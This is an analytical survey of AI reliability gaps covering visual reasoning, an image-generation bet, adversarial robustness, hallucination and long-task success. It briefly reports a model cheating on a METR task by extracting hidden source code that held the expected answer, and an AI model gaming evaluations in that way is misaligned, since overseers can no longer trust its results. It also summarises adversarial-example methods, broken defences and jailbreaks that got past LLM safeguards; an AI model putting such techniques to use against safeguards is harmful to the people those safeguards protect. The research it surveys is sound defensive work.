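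The rapid adaptation also supports a third explanation, that models have had too little training on these tasks. People rarely caption photographs with the number of hidden blocks or the exact path of a cable. Clocks are a clearer example, as Marcus notes in *Image generation* that image generators draw watches badly at any time except 10:10, the time watches usually show in advertisements.

Chen and colleagues argue for a deeper cause. They say that models turn shapes into words to reason about them, and that words can't capture the detail of a curve or a solid object. They conclude that progress may require new designs or training methods as well as more parameters, a fairly mild version of the claim that the gap is fundamental. Their comparison of model sizes supports this conclusion. In one family, the score rose from 14.6% at 4 billion parameters to 22.2% at 235 billion. On that trend,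 a model would need about 10^28 parameters to match adults. But Hendrycks and colleagues made the same kind of projection for MATH in 2021, and new training methods made it irrelevant within a few years. Gemini 3 Pro already scores more than twice as high as the largest model in that family.

The explanation that models fail because they must put shapes into words is harder to accept. If it were right, models that answer by drawing should do well on mazes and tangled lines. Chen and colleagues tried this with a version of the test in which an image generator marks the answer on the picture. The best generator scored 18.3% overall and 0% on both mazes and connecting lines. Generators may have other weaknesses, so this doesn't rule the explanation out.

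*An Exam for Active Observers* emphasises active vision, which means choosing where to look next based on what one has already seen. In VIALS-AA, models could use code and tools to inspect the images, but they often answered incorrectly even after inspecting them at length. More looking doesn't help much if a model looks in the wrong places or misreads what it finds. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same, 60% against 59%.

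### Alexander's bet on drawing

Image generators face the reverse problem of turning a description into a picture, and this makes them a second test of whether AI can combine familiar parts correctly. In June 2022 OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw a red sphere, a blue cube and a yellow pyramid, but couldn't reliably put each where the prompt said. Scott Alexander predicted that a slightly better language model would fix most such mistakes. A commenter called Vitor replied that they came from the lack of an internal world model, and that solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", or about as hard as creating human-level AI. As Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* recounts, they bet $100 on these five scenes:

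- a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, in stained glass
- a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, as an oil painting
- a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail, as digital art
- an astronaut holding a fox that is wearing lipstick, as a 3D render
- a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, as pixel art

The best generator available on 1 June 2025 would make ten images of each of five scenes. Alexander would win if, for at least three scenes, at least one image was right in every detail. These terms were generous to him. If every attempt were independent, a generator with a one-in-ten chance of getting each image right would have a 65% chance of passing a given scene and a 77% chance of winning him the bet.

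Three months later, Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google's Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he judged that it had drawn three of the five scenes correctly. Readers objected that the farmer was just a robot in a hat. Raters at the data-labelling company Surge AI then accepted only the cat scene, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

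| Date | Generator | Score | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0/5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3/5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1/5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2/5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3/5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5/5 | Alexander and Gwern |

The scores depended a lot on the judge. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* gave Imagen 3 four out of five, one more than Alexander did. Forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) put the chance of a win in 2023 at 90%, but it didn't happen. Surge AI remained confident that someone would win by 2025, but noted that DALL-E 3 still couldn't draw the bell on the tail, the lipstick on the fox or the key in the mouth. GPT-4o got all five scenes right on the first try, and the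 writer Gwern, whom both sides had accepted as judge, agreed that Alexander had won.

Alexander was largely right that better handling of language would fix the problem. DALL-E 2 worked from CLIP's numerical representations, and its developers suspected that these didn't record which colour belonged to which object. Imagen's developers instead used a large language model to process the prompt. OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 on detailed machine-written captions, and GPT-4o generates images within the language model itself. These changes went well beyond making DALL-E 2 bigger, so the bet doesn't show that scaling alone was enough.

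In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won on the agreed terms but denied that this solved compositionality. Alexander reported that GPT-4o couldn't quite draw a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a specified headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. He compared this to a person failing to keep in mind all of a long description heard once, and expected models to overcome it by drawing in stages and checking the prompt. Marcus also asked Google's Imagen 4 for horses riding astronauts, the reverse of the usual picture, and it failed all four times. By April 2026, ChatGPT Images 2.0 could draw a horse riding an astronaut who is riding a pelican on a bicycle, though the image, posted by Willison (2026), also included a road sign that nobody had requested.

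### Which parts have closed

By June 2025, AI models could draw a scene with a few related objects, a task Vitor had called AI-complete three years earlier. By January 2026, they matched the best human scores on MMMU, which tests expert questions about images. Newer models still make simple mistakes in seeing, and misreading images caused most of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' 2026 test of easy questions. The gap in combining sight and language therefore counts as partly closed, mainly through new ways of connecting images to transformers and training on both images and language.

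## Adversarial robustness: open since 2013

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a model fail, often so slightly that people can't see the difference. Resistance to such inputs is only part of the "robust" AI that Marcus called for in 2020, which also covers everyday reliability. Models can misread a clock, for example, even when nobody has altered the image.

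Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described the problem in the network that had started the deep learning boom a year earlier. They took photographs that it classified correctly, changed the pixels by amounts that people hardly notice, and got it to label a range of objects as ostriches. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they could make a close copy that the network misclassified.

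When random noise made pictures of handwritten digits hard for people to read, the networks still got about half the answers right, but much smaller, carefully chosen changes made every answer wrong. Networks with a different design or different training pictures also misclassified many of the pictures with chosen changes, so one badly trained network couldn't explain the errors. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that these networks had "intrinsic blind spots".

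### How tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation that needs only arithmetic. Suppose a single-unit perceptron labels a picture "cat" if the picture's weighted total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. A 32-by-32 colour picture contains 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. In this example, every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and the total for one picture of a cat is +3.

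Lowering every number that has a positive weight by 0.03, and raising every number that has a negative weight by 0.03, reduces the total by 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015 per number. Across all 3,072 numbers, the total falls by about 4.6, to −1.6, and the answer becomes "dog". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically move the total by about 0.0015 × √3072 ≈ 0.08.

In general the total moves by *εmn*, where *ε* is the size of each change, *m* is the average size of the weights and *n* is the number of inputs. So the more pixels a picture has, the more damage an invisible change can do. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

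Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. They also pointed out that a deep network with enough units, unlike a simple linear classifier, can represent a function that resists small changes. They blamed the vulnerability on "fundamental blind spots in our training algorithms" and proposed training networks on adversarial examples.

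### Training against the worst case

Testing a defence requires a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and may do. In the most common one, the attacker knows everything about the network and can change each pixel's red, green and blue brightness values by at most *ε*. Researchers usually test this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as horses and ships. They set *ε* to 8/255, which is 8 of the 255 steps between no brightness and full brightness. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network still gets right under attack, and ordinary accuracy is the share it gets right when the pictures are unchanged.

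Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this threat model into a training goal:

min over *θ* of E₍*x*,*y*₎ [ max over *δ* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ], where no entry of *δ* is larger than *ε*.

- *θ* stands for the network's weights.
- *x* is a picture and *y* its correct label, and E means the average over all such pairs.
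- *δ* is the attacker's change, one number for each number in the picture.
- *L* is the loss, which is high when the network is confident of a wrong answer.

The inner part finds the most damaging change to each picture, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the average damage from those changes. Finding the most damaging change exactly is too hard, so the training program searches for a damaging one in a few small steps. With the usual ten steps per picture, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as normal.

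Mądry and colleagues trained networks that correctly classified 46% of CIFAR-10 images and 89% of handwritten digits under attack. They found that networks needed to be much larger to resist attacks than to do well on unaltered images. They wrote that "secure neural networks are within reach" and invited other researchers to attack theirs.

### Defences that didn't hold

Most other defences from those years turned out not to work. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts.

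The most influential check came a year later. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences just accepted at ICLR, a leading conference. They left out defences that came with a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine worked by hiding the gradient, the calculation that tells an attacker which way to change each pixel. The blind spots remained, and an attacker could find them by estimating the gradient another way. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these seven defences completely and one partly, reducing four of them to a robust accuracy of 0%. The other two of the nine used forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network had a robust accuracy of 47%, and the other scored 15% against smaller changes.

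Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. This helped less than one would expect. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested thirteen more published defences, chosen to cover a variety of ideas, and broke every one. Most gave no more protection than a baseline model, and the successful attacks were simpler than those the defenders had tried. By 2025, over 50 published defences had failed in this way, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025).

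I̶t̶ is easy to see why self-testing fails.

Researchers who test their own defence have to devise the best attack on it, even though they have good reason to hope that none works. Athalye and colleagues noted that a defender has to rule out every attack, since an attacker needs only one that succeeds.

### RobustBench scores since 2018

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs the same set of strong attacks on every entry and lowers an entry's score if someone finds a better attack. The table lists the best CIFAR-10 entry from each year with a new record.

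| Year | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The 2018 entry is Mądry and colleagues' network. Years of attacks have lowered its accuracy under attack only two points from the 46% first reported, so the protection was real. But gains have slowed, from 22 points in the first two years to 8 in the next four. An attacker can still turn a right answer into a wrong one on a fifth of the pictures.

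*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) notes that in July 2026 the newest model on RobustBench still dated from 2024. One entry from that year scores 75.3% on the standard attacks, which would be a record, but 73.1% under an attack better suited to it. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories instead of ten, the most robust model on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 42.7% and an ordinary accuracy of 75.2%.

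Robust networks also do worse on unchanged pictures. Bunzel compared them with undefended networks of the same design and found an average accuracy loss of 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the dataset and threat model. A company that rarely faces attackers may reasonably decide that robustness isn't worth the lost accuracy.

### Proofs and their price

A certified defence uses a program to prove that no allowed change to a given picture can alter the network's answer, so the guarantee covers future attacks as well as known ones. In the linear example, changes of up to 0.03 can move the total by at most 4.6. A cat with a total of +5 can therefore be certified, because its total can't fall below +0.4, but the cat with a total of +3 can't.

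For a deep network, a verifier can compute such a range for every unit, layer by layer. The ranges get looser with each layer, so the verifier often fails to prove that a safe answer is safe. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures with a correct and proven answer. As *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out, it can never be higher than accuracy under attack.

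Training can keep the ranges tight, but it greatly reduces accuracy. RobustBench lists one verified network with a provable accuracy of 32.2%, almost the same as its 32.6% under attack. But it gets only 44.7% of unchanged pictures right, less than half the score of the undefended network. The verified network is also much smaller, which accounts for some of the difference.

Another method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote. If the vote is lopsided enough, no change to the picture below a proven limit can overturn it. This works with larger networks, but classifying so many copies takes a lot of computation, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that the proven limits are typically too small to cover changes people can't see.

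### Three explanations and what they predict

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that networks can be fooled because they rely on faint patterns in photographs that people don't notice. These patterns do help to predict the label, but a small change to the photograph can reverse them. To test this, the researchers altered pictures until a network gave a wrong answer, labelled each picture with that wrong answer, and trained a new network only on these pictures. The new network did well on ordinary photographs, even though the labels it was trained on look like nonsense to a person. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a second finding, that networks trained on pictures without the faint patterns were harder to fool but less accurate.

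This also explains why one altered picture can fool many networks, since they all learn the same patterns from similar data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines these patterns across different kinds of training and disputes that they are real properties of cats and dogs.

A second explanation is that robust learning needs more data. In 2018 Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues analysed a simple artificial task that a classifier can learn from a single example. Learning it robustly takes a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of values in each input.

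The third is that accuracy and robustness conflict. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task with one sturdy clue, which is right 95% of the time, and many weak clues that are almost always right when combined but that an attacker can reverse. They proved that a classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 99% on this task has a robust accuracy of at most 0.95/0.05 × 1% = 19%. But the proof applies only to their task. People recognise animals both accurately and robustly, so real photographs must contain better sturdy clues than the one in the task.

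| Explanation | What scaling should do |
|---|---|
| Useful but fragile patterns | Very little, unless the training goal changes too |
| Too little data | Raise robust accuracy steadily |
| Unavoidable trade-off | Raise robust accuracy only at the expense of ordinary accuracy |

The first prediction has held up for ordinary training. Chengzhi Mao and colleagues found in 2022 that CLIP, despite its large training set, misclassified most images when an attacker could change each pixel value by just 1/255 of its range.

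The best evidence on scaling adversarial training comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial pictures, and fitted a curve to the results. For perfectly realistic pictures it has the form

loss = *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β* + *E*,

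where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of pictures, and *E* is the loss that remains however large both become. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. More parameters, more pictures and more realistic pictures all helped. Using the curve to plan a larger run, the team trained the network that holds the RobustBench record, with 300 million artificial pictures. CIFAR-10 itself has 50,000 for training.

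So lack of data is part of the problem, but it doesn't seem to be all of it, because the curve levels off at about 90% robust accuracy. Even reaching that level would take around 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. The strict version of the trade-off explanation has less support, since ordinary and robust accuracy have risen together on the leaderboard.

The 90% ceiling exists because some attacks change a picture so much that people get it wrong too. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network got wrong, and they often made mistakes as well. Assuming people would get all the other pictures right, they would score about 90% on the whole set. In 727 of the pictures they checked, the attack had blurred the animal beyond recognition or made it look like a different one. Without those 727, the network scores 79.5%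 and people about 96.5%. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the attacks were designed to fool the network, and nobody can calculate which change would most confuse a human brain.

Forecasts that progress would require an impossible amount of computing have a poor record, as with MATH, and Bartoldson and colleagues themselves call for better algorithms and designs instead of more scale. Adversarial robustness differs from MATH in that researchers have been looking for a better method since 2013, and the best one they have still derives from the adversarial training that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014.

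### A superhuman Go program that loses to weak players

The Go program KataGo is strong evidence that adversarial vulnerability does not disappear once a system becomes good enough at its task. KataGo plays far better than any human professional. In November 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues announced that they had trained a second program purely to beat it. In a later version of the work, this adversary won over 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

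Amateurs can easily beat the adversary at Go. It beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges whether certain large, ring-shaped groups of stones are safe, an error that almost never matters in normal games. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned to exploit the same error without a computer's help and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program. Other top Go programs had the same weakness.

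This should have been easy to repair because the rules of Go are exact, the developers knew what the mistake was, and KataGo can generate as many practice games as it needs. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues, including several of the original team, tested three repairs by training a new adversary against each repaired program.

| Repair | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on positions that contain the known weakness | 91% |
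| Nine rounds of training against successive adversaries | 81% |
| A new program built on a transformer for images | 78% |

The first two repairs protected against the original adversary but didn't remove the general vulnerability. The third result suggests that the fault isn't specific to KataGo's type of network. A professional might lose to an unfamiliar trick once or twice, but would then work it out and stop losing to it.

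### Language models

Attackers try to make language models do things their developers trained them to refuse, or follow instructions hidden in a document. Defences that do well against a fixed list of known attacks often fail against people who adapt. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues from several AI companies and universities tested twelve recent defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, though most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never worked.

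Progress is also harder to measure. With images, anyone can check whether a pixel has changed by more than 8 steps and whether the picture still shows a horse. No such simple rule defines what an attacker may write or which answers are harmful. For this reason, *Position* (2025), a critique of the field, argues that researchers now study problems that are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate, after slow progress even on the "toy" version with images. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* adds that outsiders may lack the computing power to check published defences. The study by Nasr and colleagues partly answers that worry, but some of its researchers worked at the biggest AI companies.

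Even so, attacks have become harder. In January 2025 Anthropic reported that new filters cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. In a public challenge the following month, four participants got past them on all eight test questions. A second version, from January 2026, needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier design and refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The UK's AI Security Institute provides the most useful figure, because it measures the effort of attackers who adapt. In December 2025 the institute reported that it had found a general way around the safeguards of every system it tested. For safeguards against biological misuse, this took its experts ten minutes on one model and over seven hours on a model released six months later.

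### Why this gap has lasted

The problems in the MATH benchmark stayed the same during the three years developers spent learning to solve them, whereas an attacker chooses inputs after studying the finished defence. Gains in ordinary skill make errors rarer, which is enough to pass a fixed test, but an attacker needs only one error and can search for it. If a model fails on one input in a million, a normal benchmark will almost never catch it. Someone who tries a million random inputs has a 63% chance of finding a failure, and real attackers do much better than random because they learn from each attempt.

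Demand for robustness has probably been weaker too. A company can often manage without a robust model by limiting the number of attempts, watching for suspicious users or keeping the model's weights secret. These measures let the company sell the product, though the model itself is no harder to fool.

The gap therefore counts as open after thirteen years. The original complaint still holds for the best image classifiers, on the same kind of small pictures researchers have used throughout. To close the gap on CIFAR-10, a network would have to match people's accuracy of about 96% on the pictures that attacks don't spoil, and keep that score after outsiders had spent a year or two trying to lower it.

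## Factual and task reliability: large gains without an end to errors

Even when nobody is attacking them, language models invent facts and can fail at a task they did correctly a minute earlier. In 2020 Joshua Maynez and colleagues at Google reported that over 70% of the one-sentence news summaries they collected from models contained something the article didn't support. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers $5,000 over a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up.

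Some critics called hallucination permanent, including Emily Bender, who told the Associated Press in August 2023, "This isn't fixable." That summer Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that people would stop talking about it within about two years. Two years later, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by OpenAI researchers, described asking a leading open model to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. In three tries, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

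### Why models guess

Models make factual errors partly because of the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) argued that a model that does this well can be expected to produce falsehoods even under ideal conditions. For example, the training text contains many confidently stated birthdays, so a model that imitates it will state birthdays too, even for people whose birthdays it never learned and can't infer.

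The estimate of how often this happens uses an idea of Alan Turing's. The share of items in a sample that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, then after this stage of training a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Neither this nor the diagonal proofs make hallucination inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. Developers also train models further after the first stage, partly to reduce false statements, so something else must explain why models still guess.

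Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed mark an answer simply right or wrong, and "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess can then only help. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *c* points. A model whose chance of being right is *p* can expect

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

points from answering. That is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, the grader should set *c* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

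| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Expected score when 60% sure | Expected score when 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.60 | +0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.20 | +0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | +0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | +0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question's instructions. They argue that a separate hallucination test would do little while many other benchmarks reward bluffing. (Their paper lists the penalty at a 75% confidence threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

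The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't prove that grading is the main cause. The paper offers theory and a survey of benchmarks, but no experiment in which different grading made a model guess less. Some errors also have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and got it right, so V3 lacked a skill that R1 had.

### What a hallucination rate counts

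The test company Artificial Analysis built a benchmark with such a penalty. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models get no search tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. One question asks for the heating value of a kind of coke, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. Then

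hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. People often misread it as the share of a model's answers that are false, which can be very different. The test also has an overall index, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. The last two columns below and Claude 4.1 Opus's rate are calculated from the published figures.

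| Model, 2025 | Correct | Hallucination rate | Incorrect, of all questions | Incorrect, of answers clearly right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest rate of the four, but when it answered, it was wrong slightly more often than GPT-5. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists the lowest rate of all, 1%, for a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B. A model can achieve such a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question.

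In autumn 2026 Artificial Analysis measured rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. If each had answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra would have given false answers to 236 of the remaining 400 and Gemini 4 Argon to 16. Differences in general ability can't plausibly explain a spread that wide. All four are leading models released within a few months of each other, and Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on its general index that October. It had measured 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, from Google's previous generation, in late 2025. How readily a model guesses seems to depend mostly on choices its developer makes in training.

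A model that declined to answer questions at random would lose right and wrong answers in the same proportion. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. GPT-6 Astra must therefore have had some ability to distinguish questions it could answer correctly from those it couldn't. The comparison is imperfect, because the newer model may simply have more knowledge.

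Models' knowledge is also still limited. The highest accuracy Artificial Analysis lists is 67%, for Claude Fable 5.1, whose index of 43 implies that it got about 24% of the questions wrong. About a quarter of its clear answers were false, compared with over half of GPT-5's a year earlier, though the company has since revised the test. Fable 5.1's hallucination rate works out at around 73%, close to the rates of 2025, so that measure alone misses most of the improvement.

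None of these figures is an error rate for everyday questions. Jackson and colleagues chose questions only an expert could answer and checked that they were hard for leading models. In ordinary use, a chatbot can also search the web.

### Long tasks at 50% and 80% success

The best-known measurements of how AI systems handle work with many steps come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. METR then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve.

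The values below are from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copied them from METR's data file in October 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
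| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly twice the 50% time horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. The margins of error are wide enough that the order could be due to chance. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human task times could raise or lower any horizon by a factor of 2.3, though the doubling time hardly changed.

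Requiring a higher success rate shortens the tasks an AI can handle, because longer tasks offer more chances to go wrong. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple model in which each minute of a task carries the same risk of a fatal mistake. The chance of success then halves each time the task grows by the length of the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is log 0.8 / log 0.5 ≈ 0.32 of the 50% one. By that rule, Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon would be 5.6 hours, but METR's figure is 3.1 hours.

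Tasks of equal length also differ in difficulty, which widens the gap. GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of the tasks that were about two hours long, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. To succeed 80% of the time, a model needs tasks short enough that there are few it always fails.

The general formula, from METR (2026), is

horizon at success rate *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*),

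where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls with length. Claude Mythos Preview's two horizons imply a *β* of about 0.8. Its horizon would then be about 68 minutes at 90% success and between three and four minutes at 99%. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, since measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. The curve is also least trustworthy there. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks of two minutes.

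Still, the formula allows a rough forecast. METR's current fit has horizons doubling about every 129 days, and the 80% trend looks much like the 50% trend. Because the 80% horizon is 4.3 to 10.3 times shorter than the 50% horizon, it lags by about two to three and a half doublings. If the trend and the curve both hold, a kind of task that the newest model completes half the time should reach 80% about 9 to 14 months later, and 99% after about three years. That is slow by the standards of AI benchmarks, but it doesn't suggest a fundamental limit.

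Measuring the newest models has become difficult because only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and some models cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer to one task. METR (2026) put the model's 50% time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), included longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, but that no model met the standard on work that depends on judgment.

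Figures from real workplaces are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents perform in the company's own research. The agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but they failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's data with a benchmark projection of the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. The projection was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's internal figure was about 12 minutes, or 133 times shorter.

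That comparison is harsher than it looks, because METR never measured the 26.7 hours, and real requests include some that nobody could complete as stated. But the agent completes 80% of 12-minute tasks and still completes almost half of three-hour tasks, so length isn't the main reason it fails. The kind of task matters more, so a manager can't make the agent reliable just by giving it shorter tasks.

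### Self-driving cars

Driving is an example of a task that requires a success rate far higher than 99%. By August 2012, Google's test cars had covered 300,000 miles under computer control without an accident, with people ready to take over. Driverless cars seemed nearly ready, and companies began to promise dates. That September, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2016, Ford promised a commercial driverless fleet for 2021. In April 2019, Elon Musk said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year.

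Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, three years after Brin's date. It did not open to everyone in San Francisco until 2024. In 2025 Waymo was giving over 250,000 paid rides a week in a handful of American cities that it had mapped in detail, with remote staff to advise cars that ran into difficulty. Ford had closed its project by then, and the Tesla service that began in Austin that June still had an employee in each car.

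Rare events account for much of the delay. A car can handle thousands of ordinary trips and still meet a situation nobody planned for. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi struck her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the service a year later. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's driving software for five years, told Patel in 2025 that each additional nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work.

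Measuring the rate of rare errors also takes a long time. In the United States, about one person dies per 90 million miles driven. If a driverless car were equally dangerous, the chance of it covering *m* miles without a death would be e^(−*m*/90 million), which falls to 5% at about 270 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made essentially this calculation in 2016 and concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before companies put cars on sale.

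Injuries are more common than deaths, so comparing them takes fewer miles. Waymo reported that in 96 million driverless miles through June 2025, its cars had about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same cities, and about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The company did the analysis itself, but it used crashes that it must report by law, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. The mileage was still far too small to establish whether its cars also have fewer fatal crashes.

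### How few errors are few enough

The acceptable error rate depends on who catches the errors and how long that takes. Suppose a job takes a person *T* hours, and reviewing an AI's attempt takes *r* hours. If the person redoes the job whenever the attempt fails, delegating saves time on average when the success rate is above *r*/*T*. If review takes a quarter as long as the job, an agent that fails half the time still saves a quarter of the hours. METR's 50% horizon is a sensible guide for such work.

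AI work must be much more reliable if nobody reviews it. For a lawyer who bills $300 an hour, a five-minute check of a citation costs $25. If an invented citation brings a $5,000 fine, skipping the check makes sense only when fewer than one citation in 200 is invented. Counting the damage to the client would make the acceptable rate even lower.

| Use | What catches an error | Level that would count as closed | State of the evidence |
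|---|---|---|---|
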